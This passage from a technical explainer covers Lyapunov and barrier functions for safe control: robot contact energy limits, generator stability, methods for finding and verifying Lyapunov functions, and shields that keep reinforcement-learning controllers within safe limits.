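Suppose F is 100 newtons and k is 50,000 newtons per metre, so the tissue can store 0.1 joules. A robot part with an effective mass of 3 kilograms may hit a 1-kilogram body part at 0.52 metres per second, with a kinetic energy of 0.4 joules. If the body part is trapped against a table, all of the kinetic energy goes into the tissue, so the kinetic energy limit drops to 0.1 joules, which corresponds to 0.26 metres per second. The specification's collision model does not treat this trapped case separately.

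The force limits come partly from a study that measured pain thresholds in 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults. The estimate of the robot's effective mass is another source of error. The specification uses the payload plus half the moving mass, which is often too cautious but can be too low in some poses.

Energy is convenient to limit because it does not depend on the choice of coordinates, as *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out. However, a limit on total kinetic energy can be stricter than necessary because it also counts motion away from the person. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (2026) excludes this and other harmless motion from the limit, which allows higher speeds.

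### What an energy limit does not cover

A slow arm can still enter a forbidden place. At one centimetre per second, an arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms has only 0.00015 joules of kinetic energy, which would satisfy any of the limits above. It can still cross a 10-centimetre safety gap in ten seconds. Preventing this requires a limit on position, such as the function h(q) in Singletary and colleagues' barrier.

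An arm can also crush something without moving. Power is force times velocity, so a stationary arm pressing a person's hand against a table with 200 newtons supplies no power. Its kinetic energy is zero and its energy tank loses nothing, so a shield needs a separate force limit for this case.

A sharp tool is dangerous at speeds that are safe for a blunt one. Pressure injures tissue, so the tolerable force is the tolerable pressure times the contact area. In the collision model, the permitted speed is proportional to this force. Reducing the contact area from one square centimetre to one square millimetre would therefore reduce the 0.52 metres per second above to about 5 millimetres per second, if the stiffness stayed the same. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), no ISO standard specifies force limits for sharp contacts.

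### Keeping generators in step

The generators in an alternating-current grid have to turn in step. Let δ be a generator's angle relative to the rest of the grid and ω its difference in speed. In suitable units, the swing equation for one generator connected to a large grid is

δ'' = P − sin δ − bω,

where P is the turbine's mechanical power and sin δ the electrical power that flows into the grid. This is the pendulum's equation with a constant torque P. With P = 0.5, the generator has a stable equilibrium at 30 degrees and an unstable one at 150 degrees. Its energy function is

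V = ½ω² − 0.5(δ − π/6) + cos 30° − cos δ,

and dV/dt = −bω². V is zero at the stable equilibrium and 0.685 at the unstable one. If the generator is in the region around 30 degrees where V is below 0.685, it stays there and returns to the equilibrium.

Engineers can use this to judge whether a fault is disconnected soon enough, without simulating what happens afterwards. During a nearby short circuit, the generator may be unable to deliver any power, so the turbine speeds it up. Ignoring friction, its speed after t units of time is 0.5t and its angle has grown by 0.25t². Once circuit breakers disconnect the fault, V is cos 30° − cos δ, which stays below 0.685 until δ reaches 79.6 degrees. The breakers therefore have 1.86 units of time to act, or roughly a fifth of a second for a typical large generator.

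For several generators, the energy function has a term for each connecting line, and the limit is the function's lowest value among the unstable equilibria on the region's boundary. The standard version assumes the lines have no resistance.

### Stability built into the controller

Batteries and solar installations can help steady a grid's frequency by changing the power they supply. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) lists frequency and voltage control among the uses of safe reinforcement learning, and gives 59.8 to 60.2 hertz as an example of a permitted range. Jin writes that engineers typically add a safety layer to the learned controller or use a Simplex architecture. The energy function allows another approach.

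Suppose a battery near the generator absorbs power u(ω), which a neural network chooses from the speed difference. The energy then changes at the rate

dV/dt = −bω² − ωu(ω).

If u always has the same sign as ω, the network can only remove energy. After a lasting change in demand, the grid settles at a slightly different speed ω\*, and the network's contribution to the energy's rate of change becomes −(ω − ω\*)(u(ω) − u(ω\*)). This is never positive if u never decreases as ω rises. A designer can guarantee this by building u as a sum of ramp functions whose total slope is nonnegative everywhere. The proof then holds for any u that training produces.

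Wenqi Cui, Yan Jiang and Baosen Zhang designed frequency controllers of this kind. In simulations of the New England grid with 39 connection points, the learned controllers performed better than the best linear ones. Each device needs to measure only its own frequency, so the controllers do not have to communicate.

A similar argument works for voltage. In a linear model of a local grid, the voltage deviations v respond to the devices' reactive power through a positive definite matrix X. If each device reduces its reactive power at a rate f(v) that has the same sign as its own voltage deviation, then V = ½vᵀX⁻¹v changes at the rate −v·f(v), which is never positive. The designer does not need to know X exactly, which is useful because, as Jin notes, operators often have limited information about local grids.

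These controllers need no runtime override to remain stable. The frequency argument still holds when u is capped at the most power a battery can absorb or supply, because the capped function still never decreases. But stability does not guarantee that the frequency stays between 59.8 and 60.2 hertz after a large disturbance. To guarantee that, the designer still needs a suitable sublevel set or a shield.

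Designers can also build passivity into a learned model of a machine. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, describe networks that learn an energy function H and the matrices in

x' = (J − R)∇H + Gu, y = Gᵀ∇H.

The network computes J as A − Aᵀ and R as LLᵀ, where A and L are unconstrained matrices. J then only moves energy around and R can only remove it, so dH/dt ≤ y·u whatever the training produces. However, training does not necessarily put the minimum of H at the state where the machine should rest, so the model can be passive without having a stable equilibrium there.

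## How is a Lyapunov function found when none is known?

When a machine has no obvious energy function, a program can search for a Lyapunov function among polynomials, neural networks or short formulas. Proposing a candidate V has become fairly easy, but it is usually harder to prove that V falls at every state in a region, including untested ones. The computation needed for such a proof can rise steeply with the number of state variables.

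### Sums of squares

A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative. Pablo Parrilo turned this fact into a search method around 2000, and Antonis Papachristodoulou and Stephen Prajna used it to construct Lyapunov functions in 2002. They required V and −dV/dt to be sums of squares, which is stricter than requiring them to be nonnegative but much easier to check.

Take a mass with friction on a spring whose force is proportional to x³:

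x' = y, y' = −x³ − y.

The linearised equations have the roots 0 and −1, so this is one of Lyapunov's critical cases and linearisation cannot settle it. Try V = ax⁴ + bx² + cxy + dy². Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −cx⁴ + (c − 2d)y² + (4a − 2d)x³y + (2b − c)xy.

Setting a = b = ½ and c = d = 1 removes the mixed terms and gives

V = ½x⁴ + ½(x + y)² + ½y², −dV/dt = (x²)² + y².

Both are sums of squares and are zero only at rest. V is also radially unbounded, so the mass comes to rest from every starting state.

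A computer can search for the coefficients of V by solving a semidefinite program, the same kind of convex problem as the search for the largest ellipsoid in the Simplex architecture. Every sum of squares can be written as zᵀQz, where z is a list of products of the variables, such as x, y and x², and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The search is a semidefinite program because the entries of Q and the coefficients of V appear only linearly in the conditions. To keep V above zero away from the equilibrium, the semidefinite program can require V minus a small multiple of |x|² to be a sum of squares.

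The pendulum's equation contains a sine, but new variables make it polynomial. With s = sin θ and c = 1 − cos θ, the dynamics without torque are

s' = (1 − c)ω, c' = sω, ω' = −s − 0.1ω,

and s² + c² = 2c always holds. The energy is then E = ½ω² + c = ½(ω² + s² + c²), and −dE/dt = 0.1ω². A sum-of-squares program could therefore find the pendulum's energy without being told any physics.

A shield only needs V to fall inside a sublevel set V ≤ c. The program therefore looks for another sum of squares, σ, such that −dV/dt − σ(c − V) is also a sum of squares. Wherever V ≤ c, σ(c − V) is nonnegative, so −dV/dt must be too. For x' = −x + x³ with V = x² and c = 1, choosing σ = 2x² makes the expression zero, which proves that −dV/dt is nonnegative wherever V ≤ 1. If V and σ are both unknown, their product makes the problem nonconvex, so programs usually fix one while improving the other.

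### What sums of squares miss

The matrices grow quickly. For a V of degree 6, the list z has 9 entries with two state variables and 285 with ten.

The method can also fail on small systems, because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, by Ahmadi and Parrilo, gives a system that has a polynomial Lyapunov function of a certain degree but no sum-of-squares one of that degree. Raising the degree can help, but nobody knows in advance what degree is needed. The paper also shows that the lowest degree that works can be arbitrarily high, even for cubic systems with two variables.

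Ahmadi and Parrilo prove that deciding whether a cubic system is asymptotically stable is strongly NP-hard. In 1974 Vladimir Arnold asked whether any algorithm could decide stability for polynomial systems, and the question is still open. Such an algorithm would exist if every stable polynomial system had a polynomial Lyapunov function whose degree a program could bound in advance.

But some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo found a very simple one in 2011:

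x' = −x + xy, y' = −y.

The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that it is globally stable. Write s for x²/(1 + x²), which lies between 0 and 1. Then

dV/dt = −2s + 2sy − 2y² = −2(y − s/2)² − 2s(1 − s/4).

Neither term can be positive, and both are zero only at x = y = 0. V is also radially unbounded, so every motion converges to the origin.

*Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), Ahmadi's thesis, rules out polynomial Lyapunov functions by comparing two points on one motion. By the equations' explicit solution, a motion starting at (k, αk) reaches (e^(α(k−1)), α) after ln k units of time. For example, if x and y both start at 10, x climbs to about 8,100. As k grows, a polynomial V grows no faster than a power of k at the starting point, but exponentially at the later point for a suitable α. For large k, V would therefore have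 to rise along the motion, which a Lyapunov function cannot do. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) extends the result to rational functions, which are ratios of polynomials.

A shield can still use a polynomial here. For V = x² + y²,

dV/dt = −2x²(1 − y) − 2y²,

which is negative throughout the disc of radius 2.5 except at its centre. Other systems do not allow even this. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gives a globally stable system of degree seven that has no polynomial Lyapunov function on any neighbourhood of the equilibrium, however small.

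Ahmadi and Parrilo had conjectured that homogeneous systems, in which every term has the same degree, always have a polynomial Lyapunov function if they are stable. The cubic system of Liu and Fitzsimmons disproved this in July 2026. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol Pro to discover the system and to write the first versions of the proofs. Their system does have a rational Lyapunov function,

V = (x² + y²) · ((x² − xy + y²)/(x² + xy + y²))⁵,

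which a search restricted to polynomials would miss.

### Neural Lyapunov functions

Neural networks can approximate sublevel sets of almost any shape, and they do not require polynomial dynamics. A typical search is a loop:

1. Train a network V, and often a controller with it, on sampled states.
2. Search for a counterexample, a state where V is not positive or does not fall.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the training data and train again.
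4. If it finds none, try to prove that none exists.

Designs differ in how much they leave to this loop. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) builds positivity into the network by setting V = φᵀφ, where φ is a network whose layers output zero only when their input is zero. V is then positive definite for any weights, so training only has to make V decrease along trajectories. A sum-of-squares V has the same form, but the designer chooses the products in z instead of having a network learn them. The learned certificate of Cirrincione and Fagiolini is also positive by construction.

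Richards and colleagues keep the controller fixed and train the Lyapunov function V as a classifier. They simulate the controller from sampled states, label each state by whether the controller recovers from it, and fit a level set of V to the boundary between the two groups. They tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum.

In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained the controller and V together, using counterexamples from a solver. Their work made the loop popular, but Li, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025) that the learned controller did not have to output the right command at the equilibrium. The machine could then drift away from that state, which invalidates the proof of convergence. They subtract the network's output at the equilibrium, so that the command there is always correct.

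Charles Dawson and colleagues trained networks to serve as combined Lyapunov–barrier functions that tolerate errors in the model. Li and colleagues list this design among those checked by sampling, without a formal guarantee. Sampling is particularly weak for combined functions because, by Braun and Kellett's argument, a smooth one must violate its conditions somewhere near an isolated obstacle. The violation may cover only a small area that the samples miss.

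The loop also needs a good first controller, because otherwise counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. Li and colleagues therefore begin with a stage based on Zubov's function, which is below 1 inside the region of attraction and reaches 1 at its boundary. They train on states from both sides of the current boundary and enlarge the training area to include the states that successful motions pass through. For a pole on a cart, the final region filled less than 1% of the training area, so random sampling would rarely have found it.

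On that cart, the counterexample loop alone never produced a working controller. The first stage alone produced controllers that brought every sampled motion to rest, but none passed formal verification. With both stages, all five training runs produced controllers that passed verification.

### Between the sampled points

A condition that holds at every sampled state can fail between them. Consider

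x' = −x(1 − 3e^(−z²)), with z = (x − 0.55)/0.01,

and V = x². At x = 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1, dV/dt is negative. But around x = 0.55 there is a band about 0.02 wide where V rises. A motion that starts at 0.6 gets stuck just above 0.56 and never reaches zero.

A Lipschitz constant, L, closes such gaps by bounding how quickly dV/dt can change with distance between states. If no state is farther than τ from a grid point, dV/dt can exceed its value at the nearest grid point by at most Lτ. So if dV/dt is below −Lτ at every grid point, it is negative at the states between them too. Richards and colleagues use the sampled-time version of this test. In the example with the hidden band, L is over 150, so a grid with spacing 0.1 correctly fails the test.

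Grids become impractical as the number of state variables grows. A spacing of 0.01 between −1 and 1 takes 201 points for one variable and about 66 trillion for six. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the work by also bounding V's second and third derivatives and dividing the region more finely only where necessary. The method succeeded on six simulated systems, but the computation it needs still grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

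Satisfiability solvers instead try to prove that no state violates the condition. Researchers often use dReal, which can handle sines and exponentials by allowing a small numerical tolerance, δ. If dReal reports that no violation exists, the condition is proved. If it reports a violation within the tolerance, the condition may be false or may hold by only a small margin.

A third approach is bound propagation, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains. The tool α,β-CROWN breaks a formula into elementary steps and encloses each step between two linear functions. It combines these into one linear bound for the whole formula, whose worst value over a box of states is easy to calculate. If that value proves the condition, the box is finished. Otherwise the tool cuts the box into smaller ones, where the linear bounds are tighter, and repeats the check. This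 procedure is called branch and bound, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

A small example shows why linear bounds help. Suppose a program must prove that x − x² is below 0.3 for every x between 0 and 1. The constant bounds x ≤ 1 and x² ≥ 0 give x − x² ≤ 1, which is too weak. The program would have to cut the interval into 21 equal pieces for constant bounds to be enough. The linear bound x² ≥ x − ¼ gives x − x² ≤ ¼ without any cutting, because the two x terms cancel.

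### Near the equilibrium

All these methods have trouble close to the equilibrium, where dV/dt approaches zero. For x' = −x and V = x², dV/dt = −2x², and L is 4 for |x| ≤ 1. With a grid spacing of 0.01, the test requires dV/dt to be below −0.02, which holds only for |x| > 0.1. A grid ten times finer reduces this limit only to about 0.03, and no finite grid reduces it to zero. Likewise, dReal always finds states near the equilibrium that violate the condition to within its tolerance.

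Some researchers leave out a small box around the equilibrium, but this alone does not show what happens to a motion that enters the box. Li and colleagues instead leave out a small sublevel set, V ≤ c₁. If V falls wherever it is between c₁ and a larger level c₂, and no motion leaves the region examined, then every motion that starts where V ≤ c₂ enters the small set and stays there. This does not prove that motions converge to the equilibrium, but a shield that only has to keep the machine within limits does not need that proof.

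Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, does prove convergence. He multiplies a simple function Vₚ, already proved to work near the equilibrium, by a correction from a neural network:

V = Vₚ e^G, with G = 0 at the equilibrium.

Very close to the equilibrium, V behaves like Vₚ whatever the network has learned. Liu then checks a rescaled rate of decrease that does not shrink to zero there. For example, if x' = −x and V = x², dV/dt divided by V is −2 at every state except zero. For a small ball around the equilibrium, a program computes rigorous bounds on the network's slope and the model's higher-order terms, and a solver verifies that Vₚ falls fast enough to outweigh them. The solver then checks the rest of the sublevel set.

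### How large a system can a program verify?

Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to bound the derivatives that appear in dV/dt. The table gives the verification times and compares their regions with the largest from earlier methods, which used sampled-time models.

| System | State variables | Volume of region compared with earlier methods | Time with dReal | Time with α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
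| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2.9 times | 10.9 hours | 3.9 seconds |
| Inverted pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 6 times | 25 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 330 times | no answer | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 149,000 times, tested only | no result | 58 hours, for a smaller set |

For the quadrotor, the only proven result is that the set V ≤ 0.2 is invariant, which required checking a very thin band around its boundary. The evidence for the full region comes from tests. For a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, which has 12 state variables, more than a million sampled motions all converged, but a longer search still found states where V rises.

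Liu reports a similar limit. For a swing equation like the generator's, dReal took 1,045 seconds with 48 parallel jobs, and α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds on one graphics processor. He also verified a region for a system built around the cubic one that has no polynomial Lyapunov function. For a system with ten state variables, he tested about a million points and found no violation, which he calls numerical evidence, not a proof.

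*SCORE* (2026) calls sound certification infeasible for high-dimensional systems in which most variables affect one another. It proposes instead to estimate the maximum of dV/dt statistically, from the largest values in a random sample. The result holds with high confidence if dV/dt is well behaved near its maximum, so it is weaker than a proof for every state.

### Formulas from language models

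A short formula is often easier to verify than a neural network. For the system x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂, an older publication gives a polynomial V with eight terms. A program published in November 2026 found V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², which works on the same disc as the older polynomial.

In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) were early to use the kind of network behind language models for this search. They trained it to translate a system's equations into a formula for V. This training takes many solved examples, which nobody had, so they made their own by choosing V first and then building a system in which V cannot rise over time.

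With V = x² + y², for instance, the velocity (−x, −y) reduces V, while (−y³, xy²) runs along V's level curves and leaves it unchanged. Adding the two gives

x' = −x − y³, y' = −y + xy².

The network receives only the system's equations and has to recover the Lyapunov function V. One such network solved 84% of a set of small polynomial systems that sum-of-squares software could also solve. Twenty-five master's students each had half an hour for three problems from the same set, and together they solved 9% of the 75.

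The best network found a Lyapunov function for 10.1% of random polynomial systems with up to five equations, compared with 0.7% for a sum-of-squares program and 2.1% for the best other neural tool. Many of these systems may be unstable, so the highest possible score is unknown. The network also rediscovered a Lyapunov function for Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo's system.

*SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026), the source of the three-term formula above, uses a small language model to propose only the terms of V, such as x₁² or x₁e^(x₁), and a convex program to calculate their coefficients. Fu and colleagues also kept only the terms from the 2024 network's answers and recalculated the coefficients. This raised that network's successes from 141 to 263 of 600 systems, because it had often produced suitable terms with the wrong coefficients.

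They gave every method five minutes per system and the same final checks:

| Method | 600 generated systems | 109 systems from the literature |
|---|---|---|
| SLyM | 326 | 92 |
| SOSTOOLS (sums of squares) | 174 | 68 |
| Network of Alfarano and colleagues | 141 | 41 |
| Best neural tool | 77 | 63 |

A third of the generated systems are not polynomial, so SOSTOOLS cannot handle them. On the 400 polynomial ones, the lead was much smaller, at 218 to 174. The final checks combine formal methods with dense sampling, so a success in this table is not always a complete proof.

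*A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) finds formulas without a language model. It represents V as a tree of operations and uses optimisation to choose which operation goes where.

### Machine-checked proofs

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song et al., 2026) accepts only candidates with a complete proof. A language model proposes a Lyapunov or barrier function, and a controller if the system needs one. Satisfiability solvers then check each condition. If a solver times out or is inconclusive, a language model writes a proof in Lean, whose small trusted core checks every step. Error messages and counterexamples from failed proofs and candidates guide the next attempt.

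In one of their examples, the state must stay out of a disc around (2, 2), and the dynamics are

x₁' = x₂ + u₁, x₂' = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂.

The model proposed h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², with u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). Solvers proved three of the four conditions, but the one applicable solver timed out on the requirement that h rise wherever h = 0. On that circle,

dh/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) − (1.4 − 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

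The first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂², which equals 1, the third is at least −0.7, and the last is never negative, so dh/dt is at least 0.3. Lean accepted the model's third attempt at writing out this argument.

LLM2Cert proved certificates for 81 of 105 systems, including 8 of 14 new high-dimensional ones. With a single proposal and no feedback, it proved certificates for 63. Solvers alone verified the certificates for all the polynomial systems among the 81, in less than two seconds on average. Of the other 40, solvers alone verified 18, Lean alone verified 34, and the two together verified all 40.

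Cao and colleagues also tested five older methods on the 51 systems that at least one of those methods could handle. The methods verified 19 systems by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates passed exact checking. Of the other eight, four relied on an inconclusive answer from dReal and four came from a sum-of-squares method. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the same 51 systems.

LLM2Cert's main drawback for shield designers is that it accepts any set that meets the conditions, without trying to make the set large. The neural methods of Li and colleagues train for a large set but are harder to verify. Cao and colleagues suggest combining neural search with their own verifier, partly because the older methods solved two systems that LLM2Cert did not.

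## Can a controller keep learning under a shield?

A controller can keep learning under a shield, and it may learn faster at first because the shield rules out many useless actions along with the dangerous ones. But the shield needs a Lyapunov function or a backup controller before learning starts, and the trained network may still be unsafe without the shield.

A common rule in reinforcement learning is to take the action with the best estimated result 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. A bad choice does no damage in a simulator, but no simulator matches the real machine exactly, so a controller may need further training on the machine itself. The shield then has to work from the first trial, when the controller performs worst.

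### Choosing only among safe actions

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an early solution. An engineer first writes several controllers that all lower the same Lyapunov function L. The learner only chooses which of them runs next, for a fixed period. It can choose well, badly or at random, and L falls in every case. Their main theorem is as follows:

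*Let T be a set of target states, and let L be positive outside T. If every available action, from every state outside T, either leads into T or lowers L by at least Δ, then the system enters T within L/Δ steps, rounded up.*

If the system stayed outside T for that many steps, L would fall to zero or below, which is impossible because L is positive outside T. L also never exceeds its starting value on the way to T, so the system stays in a sublevel set of L. The proof requires no assumptions about the learner.

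Random disturbances can make it impossible to guarantee that L decreases. A second theorem covers this case if L has an upper limit and the probability that L decreases by at least Δ never falls below some positive number. The system then reaches T with probability 1, but it may take a very long time.

Perkins and Barto tested the method on a simulated pendulum like the running example, but without friction. The task was to swing it up from rest and bring it almost to a standstill at the top, as quickly as possible. The motor's torque was limited to 0.225, which can hold the rod at most 13 degrees from the bottom, so the motor had to swing the pendulum back and forth.

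Without friction, dE/dt = ωu, so a torque in the direction of motion raises the energy. Once E reaches 2, the motor can switch off and the pendulum rises to the top by itself. The Lyapunov function is therefore L = 2 − E, the energy the pendulum still needs. Two controllers push in the direction of motion, one with full torque and one with half. Both use less torque where it would otherwise almost balance gravity, because the pendulum could stall there.

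Perkins and Barto compared four sets of actions and did 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials for each. After every learning trial, they ran a test without learning or random actions. They stopped any trial that reached 900 periods of one time unit each. The table gives times in the same units.

| Actions available | Success in first ten tests | Average time, first ten tests | Average time, last 1,000 tests | Longest learning trial |
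|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two energy-raising controllers | 100% | 25.4 | 21.0 | 34.6 |
| The same two, and constant torque either way | 96.0% | 70.7 | 19.8 | 80.9 |
| Constant torque either way | 82.4% | 222 | 19.5 | 171 |
| Constant torque and a balancing controller, no switch-off at E = 2 | 50.4% | 584 | 18.7 | stopped at 900 |

Only the first learner reached the goal in every trial. The second had the same two energy-raising controllers but could also take other actions, and some of its tests ran out of time. The first learner therefore succeeded every time because it was restricted to safe actions, not just because they were available.

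The second learner also shows that a guarantee "with probability 1" can be weak. In learning trials, it picked one of the energy-raising controllers at least 5% of the time. If 40 such choices in a row were needed, the theorem would rely on an event with a probability of about 10⁻⁵². In practice, however, the longest learning trial took 81 units of time.

### What the restriction costs

After training, the restricted learner was the slowest of the four. At the end of each swing, the pendulum moves slowly and the motor can add little energy. Pushing against the motion shortly before the turn is faster, because it loses some energy but brings the pendulum back to high speed sooner. The restricted learner could not do this because it was never allowed to let the pendulum's energy fall.

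The first learner needed 1.2 to 1.5 units longer because it had to make progress at every step. The energy limit did not cause this loss, since the motor also switched off at E = 2 in the second and third set-ups, which kept the energy within the same limit. A barrier condition on E would have kept the limit without requiring progress at every step.

The same trade-off appeared on a simulated arm with three joints, where the cost combined distance from the target with the torque used. Perkins and Barto added an override, which would now be called a switching shield, to each of four controllers. A trusted controller took over if the original one did not make L fall fast enough or if the arm was already close to the target. Without random disturbances, the average cost in the last tests was 320 for the learner with the override and 284 for the learner without it. But in the worst single test,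 the cost was 2,412 with the override and 244,510 without it.

The comparison also changes if the learner never stops exploring. In the last learning trials, when 10% of actions were random, the restricted learner's average cost was 353 and the unrestricted learner's was 442. A random choice does less harm when all the choices are safe, so the restriction suits a machine that keeps learning while in use.

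The method requires a Lyapunov function and the machine's equations. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that if the equations are known, the learner could train in simulation, where safety is not an issue. Learning on the real machine matters most when the equations are partly unknown.

### A safe region that grows with data

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) starts with approximate equations for the machine, a Lyapunov function V and a controller that works near the equilibrium. A Gaussian process, a statistical model, learns the difference between the equations and the machine's actual behavior. For each state and input, it gives a predicted next state and a standard deviation σ, which is small near earlier measurements and large elsewhere.

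Suppose the true next state is always within βσ of the prediction, for some number β. If V changes by at most K per unit of distance, then V(next) is at most V(predicted) + Kβσ. The method uses this worst case in a cycle:

1. Find the highest level c for which the worst case is below V(now) at every grid point where V ≤ c. A margin covers the states between grid points.
2. Among the states and inputs whose next state is sure to remain in this region, try the one with the most uncertain result.
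3. Update the statistical model, improve the controller and compute the region again.

Suppose V is 0.30 at some state, the model predicts 0.27 for the next step, and Kβσ is 0.05. The worst case is 0.32, so V might rise and the state fails the test. If nearby measurements reduce Kβσ to 0.02, the worst case becomes 0.29, and the state passes if the margin for the grid is below 0.01.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every region certified during learning lies inside the true region of attraction and no experiment leaves that true region. If δ is 0.05, the model's error bounds hold simultaneously for all states, inputs and updates with a probability of at least 95%, so the remaining 5% is not the chance of an accident in each trial. To choose β, which scales the width of these bounds, the designer needs to know in advance how irregular the unmodelled part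 of the dynamics can be.

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) described an earlier method that learned the region from experiments in a similar way. The 2017 method also changes the controller as it learns, which can enlarge the region itself.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum with a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial equations had too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. However, they found the theoretical β too cautious and set it to 2. The check for a decrease is then reliable at each state taken separately, but Lyapunov's argument needs a decrease at all of them. The 1 − δ guarantee therefore does not cover this experiment. The grid also limits the method to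 machines with few state variables.

### A budget for accidents

Some researchers use the term "Lyapunov function" for a weaker kind of safety. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) consider a system whose next state is partly random. Each state x has an accident cost d(x), which might be 1 on an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. A policy counts as safe if the expected total cost of a run is at most a chosen limit d₀.

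Their Lyapunov function L is never negative, is zero once the run has ended, and satisfies

L(x) ≥ d(x) + expected L(next), with L(start) ≤ d₀.

L(x) is an upper limit on the expected number of accidents from state x onward. At each step, the expected number of accidents in that step plus the average value of L at the next state must be at most L(x). Adding up the steps shows that the expected total number of accidents is at most L(start), and so at most d₀. The learner can check the per-step inequality one state at a time, and it is linear in the probabilities with which the learner chooses its actions.

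The limit d₀ applies to the average over runs, so a single run can exceed it. With d₀ = 5, a policy could hit no obstacles in 95 runs out of 100 and hit 100 obstacles in each of the other five. An invariant set would rule out all of these accidents. The two kinds of safety are the same only when d₀ is zero. In that case L is zero at the start, so d must be zero there and L must be zero at every state that can follow. The states with L = 0 therefore form an invariant set without accidents.

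Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid where obstacles typically covered 30% of the area and 5% of moves went in a random direction. The learning programs began with random policies, so they were not safe from the start, but once they had found a policy within the limit on expected costs, their later policies stayed within it. Learners that only received a penalty for accidents were more likely to exceed the limit during training. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extends the approach to continuous actions and also limits expected costs.

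### Rewarding the network for staying in an ellipsoid

Lui Sha, who proposed the Simplex architecture, is also among the authors of a method called Phy-DRL. In it, the network only adds to the command of a simple linear controller. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the input as

u = u_net + Fx.

They use a linear model of the machine to calculate the matrix F and the largest ellipsoid V = xᵀPx ≤ 1 that fits within the machine's limits. They call this ellipsoid the safety envelope. The calculation resembles Seto and Sha's from 1999, and it ensures that if the linear model were exact, V would shrink to at most αV in each step, where α is below 1.

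The safety part of the reward is

r = V(next, by the linear model without the network) − V(next, measured).

If r is at least α − 1 at every step, the envelope is invariant. The proof takes one line:

V(next) = V(by the linear model) − r ≤ αV + 1 − α ≤ 1.

With α = 0.9, for example, V may end up as much as 0.1 above the linear model's prediction. The network can use this room to improve performance, but it may also have to make up for errors in the model.

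The reward encourages the network to meet the condition, but nothing enforces it at runtime. Someone has to verify that the trained network meets the condition at every state in the envelope, and Cao, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this check is not yet practical. They also note that if the linear model is too inaccurate, there may be no policy that keeps the machine inside the envelope.

They first simulated a pole on a cart, using a linear model that ignored friction. The linear controller alone was unsafe. After 75,000 training steps, Phy-DRL kept the system in the envelope, while a network without the linear controller did so from a much smaller set of starting states.

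The second test used a four-legged robot on snowy and wet roads at four commanded speeds. Its body height had to stay within 13 centimetres of 24 centimetres, its body had to stay within about 10 degrees of its heading, and its speed error could not exceed the commanded speed. Phy-DRL met these limits in all four conditions after a million training steps. A network without the linear controller broke them in every condition, even after ten million steps. But Phy-DRL stayed in the smaller envelope only at the two more moderate speeds. At the other two, the envelope was not invariant, so the theorem does not explain why the robot stayed safe.

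### A teacher for the network

*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), a later paper by the same group, adds a runtime shield. A Phy-DRL network, called the student, keeps learning on the real machine. When V reaches a threshold below 1, a model-based controller called the teacher takes over for a fixed time. The teacher has the simpler task of keeping the machine safe, and it recalculates its linear model from the machine's current state. The machine's safety therefore depends on the teacher's success rather than the student's. The group tested the design on a pole on a cart and on a real four-legged robot.

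The teacher also corrects the student's training data. Suppose the linear controller proposes −0.2, the network adds 0.5, and the teacher applies −0.4 instead. The program replaces the network's 0.5 with −0.2, because adding −0.2 to the linear controller's command gives −0.4. The student then trains on a safe action and the result of that action.

*Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) has the teacher steer towards a scaled-down version of the current error, which lies inside the region where the student may learn. The robot can therefore return to learning without first coming close to its ideal state. *Real-DRL* (2025) describes an indoor experiment with both a runtime learner and Phy-DRL on a real robot.

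### A shield with a learned model

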